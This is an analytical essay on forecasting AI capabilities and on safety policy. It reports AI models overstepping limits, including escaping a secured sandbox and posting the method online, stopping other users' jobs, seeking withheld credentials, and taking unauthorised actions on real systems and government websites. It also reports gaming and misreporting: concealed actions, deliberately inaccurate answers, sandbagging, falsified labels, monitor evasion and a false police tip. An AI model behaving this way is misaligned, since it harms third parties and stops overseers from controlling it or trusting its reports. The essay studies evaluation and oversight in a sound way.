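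In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, which it lowered to about 12 after correcting a calculation error. The 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra did not take the number literally. She found it more persuasive that, of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 32 hours in ten more months if it doubled every seven months, the old rate, and 68 hours if it doubled every four. Her median forecast could be right only if progress slowed sharply. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

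The latest results suggest this correction may have gone too far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again.

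### Measuring beyond 16 hours

METR measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January set of tasks. The measurement requires tasks that the model fails, and the set had only 31 tasks that take humans 8 hours or more. METR had timed humans on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which shows how much precision METR had lost. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would take about eleven months to grow that much. If the true horizon was 55 hours, the estimate of 16 hours was seven months behind. The safety margin example in the previous section allowed for a test error of only two months.

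METR has therefore started using other evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based that judgement mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and, according to Faisal, found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Growth has not fallen back towards the old rate in 2026, although some observers had expected it to once companies could no longer increase reinforcement learning so quickly.

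These results allow a rough test of the doubling times METR published in January. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra appeared about ten months later.

| Doubling time used | Expected horizon after ten months |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 15 hours |
| 131 days | 26 hours |
| 89 days | 55 hours |

A 40-hour working week falls between the last two figures. A forecaster who used the trend since 2019 would have been wrong by a factor of 2.6, and one who used either of the more recent trends by a factor of about 1.5. Recent data gave better forecasts here, but in January nobody could be sure that the newer trends would last.

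The update also includes tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they may be catching up. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs as borderline, while a year earlier every model was clearly below the required standard. There are still too few of these tasks to show a trend.

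### Several curves with the same past

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to decide what shape of curve to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's January data. One is a straight line on a log scale, which means a constant doubling time. Two allow the doubling time to shrink, and the fourth levels off. All four fit the past data about equally well.

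| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising curves give predicted dates that differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour a constant doubling time or a slight acceleration. The analyst then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

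The data don't settle which shape is right, so forecasters need another reason to prefer one. Cotra suggests a reason to expect acceleration. A team can split a month-long project into parts, which it can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any length by dividing the work among themselves. The measured horizon would then rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, because team members also need to understand the whole project.

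AI's help with AI research is another possible cause of acceleration. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote in November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Someone who assumed a constant doubling time would forecast a much later date from the same history.

### Test tasks and real work

A forecast that is right about a benchmark can still be wrong about what people can do with the model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Naam's figures, as reported by Faisal, models have an 80% success rate on real tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's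 well-known 2025 scenario, was more than 100 times too high by this measure.

Some of this gap may come from tasks that no model could complete, for example because the instructions are wrong. The model from earlier has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If 15% of its real tasks are impossible, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It manages that only on tasks of about 15 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls from 1 hour to about 15 minutes even though its ability hasn't changed. Naam discusses this objection.

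Horizons at 80% success are also harder to estimate than horizons at 50%. The analysis with four curves estimated that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got figures about twice as high as METR's.

Still, METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam's criticism therefore applies strongly to forecasts of how soon AI will replace researchers. It applies less to hacking, which is more like METR's tasks than like office work because attempts are easy to check and repeat.

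### Which forecasts have been good

Forecasts have been most accurate when they covered about a year and averaged over many skills. In the AI Digest survey, the ratio of actual to predicted gain was 1.06 for RE-Bench, 0.56 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.74 for Cybench, 1.35 for OSWorld and 1.04 for FrontierMath. The average is 1.15, so overall progress was only 15% faster than the median forecast. This is weaker evidence than five independent successes would be, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. It is still better evidence than a collection of famous predictions, because AI Digest chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

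Forecasts about particular skills have been much less reliable. The gain in hacking was 74% larger than expected, and the median forecaster thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its rating for biological and similar weapons, but it did. Forecasters underestimated both abilities, which are among those that worry safety teams most. In the same year they overestimated progress in ordinary programming, so a developer can't correct the problem by raising every forecast by the same amount.

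New methods have caused the largest errors in timing. The seven-month trend fit models from 2019 to early 2025 well, but it became misleading after companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Greenblatt knew about that method but overestimated how much it would add by August 2025. Forecasts of its effects improved only after several models had been trained with it.

A forecast can also be too fast in one respect and too slow in another. According to Naam, *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real tasks that models could complete. But Mowshowitz notes that AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic several months earlier than in the scenario.

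## What knowing a model's abilities does not tell about its behaviour

Premise 3 is that developers who know what a model will be able to do also know which safeguards it needs. Premise 4 is that safeguards and lessons from weaker models will still work on the new model. Anthropic's early use of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of both, because the company recognised the model's unusual strength in time to prepare for it.

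### The 24-hour review

Anthropic held its 24-hour review because it worried that such a strong model might damage the company's own systems. During the review, only a small group of testers could use the first deployable version, and Anthropic kept that version out of the tools in which Claude works as an agent. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

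In one assessment, another AI model tested Mythos Preview in invented scenarios to see whether it would misbehave. The testers repeated this after suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognised a test. They also gave it a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities. Security specialists pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

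The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead, though it noticed some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had skipped. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

### What internal use revealed

Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one behavioural test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model broke out and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

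Another researcher asked the model to stop one test job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. It also published internal technical material against a user's wishes and searched for login details that staff had withheld. In a few cases it seemed to hide what it had done. In one, it obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate.

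Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and the company estimates that the model tried to conceal forbidden actions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and has not seen equally severe misbehaviour from the final version. But it admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first started using the early versions.

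### Why the tests missed it

The worst incidents happened in long working sessions on computers connected to a network. The AI auditor could not easily fake such sessions convincingly, and because the behaviour was rare, testers would have needed a great many sessions to see it. A small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, but including more people would have defeated the purpose of the review. The 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

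Training had given some hints, as the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of all episodes, always to complete the task at hand. Anthropic had seen loosely similar cheating before it deployed the model, but did not know how that would carry over to real work. It did act on some of the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February because the model had begun writing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

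### Better behaved and still riskier

All the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on every assessment that isolated the model's propensities. The company still thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Staff similarly gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it worked so well.

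A simple formula shows how risk can rise while behaviour improves. If people use a model $N$ times, a share $r$ of those uses go wrong, and each failure does an average amount of damage $d$, the expected damage is

$$D = N\,r\,d.$$

Suppose a new model's failure rate is half the old model's, but people let it work alone five times as often and each failure does three times as much damage. The expected damage is then $5 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 7.5$ times as high. To keep the expected damage level, the failure rate would have to fall to a fifteenth of the old model's.

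Knowing a model's abilities helps a developer estimate $d$. It also helps to some extent with $N$, because people predictably rely more on better tools. But it gives little information about $r$. For example, a developer who knows that a model can break into networks knows how bad a failure could be, but not how often to expect one. Premise 3 is therefore partly true.

Someone who trusts advance knowledge of a model's abilities can count this case as a success, because Anthropic noticed the model's strength during training, tested it before wide use, monitored it afterwards and improved the later versions. Without the early signs of strong ability, it would not have held a review. A critic can reply that Anthropic knew the model was strong, looked for bad behaviour and still missed the most worrying kind. The company could correct its mistake only because the failures were survivable, unlike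 a failure at the first critical try.

The case provides less evidence about hidden goals, since Anthropic found none. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the overall risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for earlier models, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued goals of its own. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questions how reliable the assessment was, but doesn't consider this critical yet because models at this level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. This reason will become weaker as models become more capable.

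### Containing a model without trusting it

A developer could try to avoid having to predict a model's behaviour by assuming the model will do the worst it can and building safeguards to match. Premise 3 would then require only knowledge of the model's abilities. Several incidents in 2026 show how hard this approach is in practice.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computers during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the correct configuration of the test environment. It suspects that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing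 a narrow goal. Anthropic had not detected misalignment this severe in its checks before release.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it deliberately gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

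A developer can use a forecast of a model's abilities to decide how strong the containment has to be, but not to predict whether somebody will configure it wrongly or give the model access that turns out to be unwise. Containment is still worth having. After the incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its own containment software to reach outside systems. At OpenAI, models did escape from a sealed environment, using a previously unknown flaw.

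### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Hacking tests are unusual because they reward a model for getting round obstacles. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported milder behaviour of the same type. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or access check, and evaded the limits on its own web tool. Some websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States.

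The cases the report describes in detail arose in everyday work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). Anthropic calls the common pattern "persistence", because in most cases the model couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but expects people to keep giving models ambiguous tasks every day.

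IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a murder, falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. Writing a false statement in a web form takes very little skill, so a safety policy that tightens only when a model becomes unusually capable would not have caught this.

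Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than those from the summer. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

### Which safeguards and lessons carry over

Premise 4 requires developers to notice what they can learn from weaker models. The earliest of the four hacking incidents involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, a month before wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic found it only in August, because an earlier search of about 141,000 test transcripts had left out the set that contained it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

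Once developers have noticed a problem, they can often train a later model to avoid it. After its models escaped from the sealed environment, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not built any training exercises to match this test, so the effect of the training seems to have carried over to a new situation.

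It carried over less well to a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which simulated a difficult hacking exercise with apparent access to the internet. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A developer who had seen only the results from the planted shortcut might have concluded that the problem was solved.

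Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises are one cause of such behaviour. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. None of the public models that Anthropic put through the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. Earlier, during a month-long freeze in the spring, the company had flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. Fixing faulty exercises should help with later models too, provided that staff can check new exercises as fast as the company produces them, which they could not do in early 2026.

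Monitoring carries over less reliably from one model to the next, because a model's growing ability can undermine it directly. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do much more than they could without writing any reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that if the trend continues, its current monitoring will soon give much less assurance of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who had tested this safeguard only on the previous model would have overestimated how well it works on Astra.

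### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Good behaviour in a test may therefore mean that the model behaves well in general, or only that it recognised the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that a model may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

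Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. At a high setting for reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Ivanov notes that Apollo had already had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which showed such strong awareness of being tested that Apollo could not properly assess it.

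Forkast reports that Apollo found spoken awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or might just mention them less. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 27.7% and 43%, suggest that such rates depend heavily on the tests and the exact version of the model. Anthropic looked inside Mythos Preview for unspoken awareness. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found signs that the model had considered that it might be in a test.

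Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning about being in a test, and the amount of covert behaviour changed. The effect was clear but partial, possibly because removing the visible reasoning leaves some hidden awareness behind.

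The size of the resulting error depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose that it misbehaves in a share $r$ of situations that it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share $s$ of the tests, the testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-s)\,r.$$

With $s = 0.5$, roughly Astra's highest rate, the tests would underestimate the problem by half, and a cautious developer could allow for that. With $s = 0.99$, they would underestimate it by a factor of 100. An average rate of awareness doesn't show which value of $s$ applies, because a model might fail to recognise most routine tests and still recognise nearly every scenario that invites it to do something terrible.

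Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the test exaggerated the danger. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it, so testers can't safely dismiss the result.

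OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by building a test from 54,218 real tasks that employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to its last step and let Astra continue from there, while another AI imitated the computer's responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, most of which came from other models. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged when GPT-5.6 Sol did the same tasks. The reduction was about 57% among tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still might.

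### Abilities that tests fail to draw out

Tests can also understate what a model can do, so testers use elicitation, the effort to draw out its full ability. In its biological and chemical tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model software tools, rewrote prompts after studying its failures, and used a version trained without the usual safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. Anthropic reported the best result from several versions of the model.

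Even careful testing can underestimate a model's abilities. Mythos Preview was still improving in outside tests of its hacking ability when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound. An attacker who let the model process more text might get further. Anthropic also admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model.

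Users sometimes discover an ability only after a model's release. For example, the benefit of prompting models to write out their reasoning became known only after GPT-3's release, and it required no change to the model. If a similar technique worked for a dangerous task, the developer would have chosen safeguards for a less capable model than the one it released.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would make elicitation harder still. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when instructed to without being detected by monitors designed to catch it. The company has mainly seen such evasion when it asked for it. But the result means that a low score on a dangerous task now depends partly on the model's propensities, so a developer has to know something about the model's behaviour before relying on the score.

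### What a clean record can hide

Even if a model never recognised a test, a serious failure could be too rare for testers to see. Suppose that a model fails in a share $p$ of uses, independently each time. The chance that it passes 10,000 trials without a failure is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

A model that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The clean record would be quite surprising only if the rate were higher than that. If people then use the model 100 million times, it could fail up to about 30,000 times.

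| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Possible failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate could be zero. A developer could tolerate a few hundred cases of most failures and correct the model as the cases were discovered. But even one case in 100 million uses would be too many if nobody could undo the failure, and no developer can run 300 million realistic trials of long working sessions before release.

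Published tests are much smaller than that. The full behavioural audit of Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions. If a model did something alarming in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary sessions, 2,300 such sessions would have only about a 2% chance of revealing it. Auditors improve their odds by choosing scenarios that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, but the results then don't measure how often it would happen in normal use. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 employee tasks, neither model was flagged for taking part in a broader harmful plan, a result compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000.

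Apollo's work on Astra shows that a test with too few runs can miss rare misbehaviour. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

Developers can learn more from each trial if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test.

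A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request in many ways. If it refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, an ordinary test with one answer per request will almost certainly record a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They either collect many answers to the request or calculate the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer. Most of the danger usually comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so their forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test.

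Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values approximately follow

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 100. The number of zeros has halved, from four to two. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed 1 time in 10, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 3. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 requests, none of which worked reliably, that one probably will after release.

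The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast within a factor of ten is still coarse, since a predicted chance of 1 in 1,000 could turn out to be 1 in 100. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

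They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a Claude model up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the small test made the model prefer the bad choice. In those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

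These results support a limited version of premise 3, in which developers measure propensities separately and forecast how they will show up at scale. The method has been checked only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what an agent would do during a long task. The method also takes a lot of compute when every answer has to be sampled many times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities, which could be used in such forecasts.

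### When use stops resembling the test

Jones and colleagues assume that requests in the test and in real use come from the same distribution, meaning each type of request is as common in the test as in real use. They point out that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new purposes as it improves. The calculation for clean records relies on the same assumption. If a test leaves out a type of situation, even a million successful trials provide no evidence about it.

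How often a model misbehaves depends on the situations it is used in, as the incidents with Claude show. Unauthorised actions were extremely rare across all of Anthropic's transcripts, but Mythos 5 took them in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%, when it had a hard hacking task, live internet access and none of the usual safeguards against hacking. Suppose a model fails in 20% of such situations and never elsewhere. If they make up 1 in 100,000 uses, it fails in 1 of every 500,000 uses overall. If people start giving it such work a thousand times as often, its overall failure rate rises a thousandfold too, though its propensities haven't changed.

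Developers can keep a test close to real use by drawing it from recent work, as OpenAI did with its employees' tasks. OpenAI notes that such a test is more informative about internal use than about outside customers' use, which differs. A test drawn from recent work also represents real use poorly when a new model is good enough to change what people ask for. Anthropic's 24-hour review, for example, included a week of real requests, but staff had written them for weaker models.

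## Using forecasts to set safety margins, triggers and staged releases

Premise 5 is that developers act on warnings. A company that gets a warning has to confirm it with tests, build safeguards, and hold the model back if the safeguards aren't ready in time. AI abilities keep growing in the meantime, so this work has to begin well before any model is dangerous.

### How early precautions have to start

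Suppose that testing takes one month and building safeguards takes six. If ability doubles every $d$ months, then over those seven months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{7/d}.$$

The company therefore has to start while its best model is still below the dangerous level by that factor. In an invented example, the dangerous level is a time horizon of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in seven months | Horizon at which precautions must start |
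|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 12 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.8 times | 10 hours |

A company whose models have a time horizon of 20 hours might assume a doubling time of seven months and schedule the safeguards needed at 40 hours accordingly. If the true doubling time is four months, those safeguards will be three months late.

Like the margin for jumps, this margin has to grow with the time between tests and the error in them. With a test every three months and a doubling time of four months, the factor rises to $2^{10/4}$, or about 5.7. If the test might also understate ability by half, the factor doubles to 11.3, and precautions have to start when models can finish tasks that take people about 3.5 hours. Leading models passed that level between August and November 2025, roughly a year before GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people a working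 week. A cautious company would have had to pay for safeguards about a year before it could show they were needed.

### Anthropic's rule of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) included a margin of this kind. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

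Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to get the same performance without later improvements in method. It promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be dangerous. If a model triggered them before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Staff would also forecast each new model's abilities before training it, but only to inform executives and the board.

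In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger in one test and have four times as much effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$ before the dangerous level. A later version of the policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year because developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. At that rate, effective compute would grow by the remaining factor of 1.5 in about 2.2 months, or 1.1 months if progress were twice as fast.

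Either would be long enough for a month of testing but far too short for building safeguards. Anthropic could accept such a small margin because it had promised to stop training until the safeguards were ready. A company that meant to continue training would need a margin of about 14 times, which is 3.6 to cover the seven months multiplied by 4 for the gap between tests. If the pace doubled, it would need about 52 times. A credible promise to pause can therefore replace most of the margin.

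### A buffer that could not be measured

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no techniques for confidently predicting how far a model was from the threshold. It had relied on rough estimates instead. It thought that the danger was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

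The company dropped the number in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval for testing but extended the three months to six, because the shorter period had led to rushed work. It also shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to show that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold; otherwise the company would treat the model as though it had crossed it. This rule gives some protection against bad forecasts, because uncertainty leads to more safeguards.

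The same policy also shows how a company can use a measure of progress to avoid testing. A model needed no further tests if its effective compute was less than four times that of the last fully tested model, unless six months of other improvements had accumulated or the officer in charge of the policy asked for tests.

### Safeguards before proof of danger

Anthropic soon had to apply the new burden of proof. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards but one of its next models might. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that acting early let the company develop and refine the measures before it depended on them.

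The safeguards included separate AI programs that checked requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, giving staff a better chance of noticing.

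This is the clearest case supporting premise 5. Staff expected a coming model to have a dangerous ability, built the safeguards, and had them working at release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that staff began preparing in anticipation of later models.

Two details make the success less impressive. The 2023 policy had already listed the ASL-3 measures as in preparation, 20 months before Opus 4. Anthropic might have worked faster under more pressure, but six months looks optimistic as a general estimate for such preparation. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in 20 months. The company also narrowed the security standard in the month it first applied it, excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can request access to the weights. It argued that the weapons risk was more likely to come from outsiders who tricked the model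 into helping them, and that few employees could steal the model.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with one in which it no longer promised to stop if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, the main reason is a problem of collective action. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. In 2023 Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

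It had also become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In terms of the earlier calculation, testing now took longer than a generation of models.

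Williams and Freund also argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave a company a motive not to admit that its model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict trigger can therefore make a company less honest in the measurements that the trigger depends on.

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger, unlike a published report. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have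 got the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about the limits is better than making a commitment the company would not keep.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals. The policy also keeps some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

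| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

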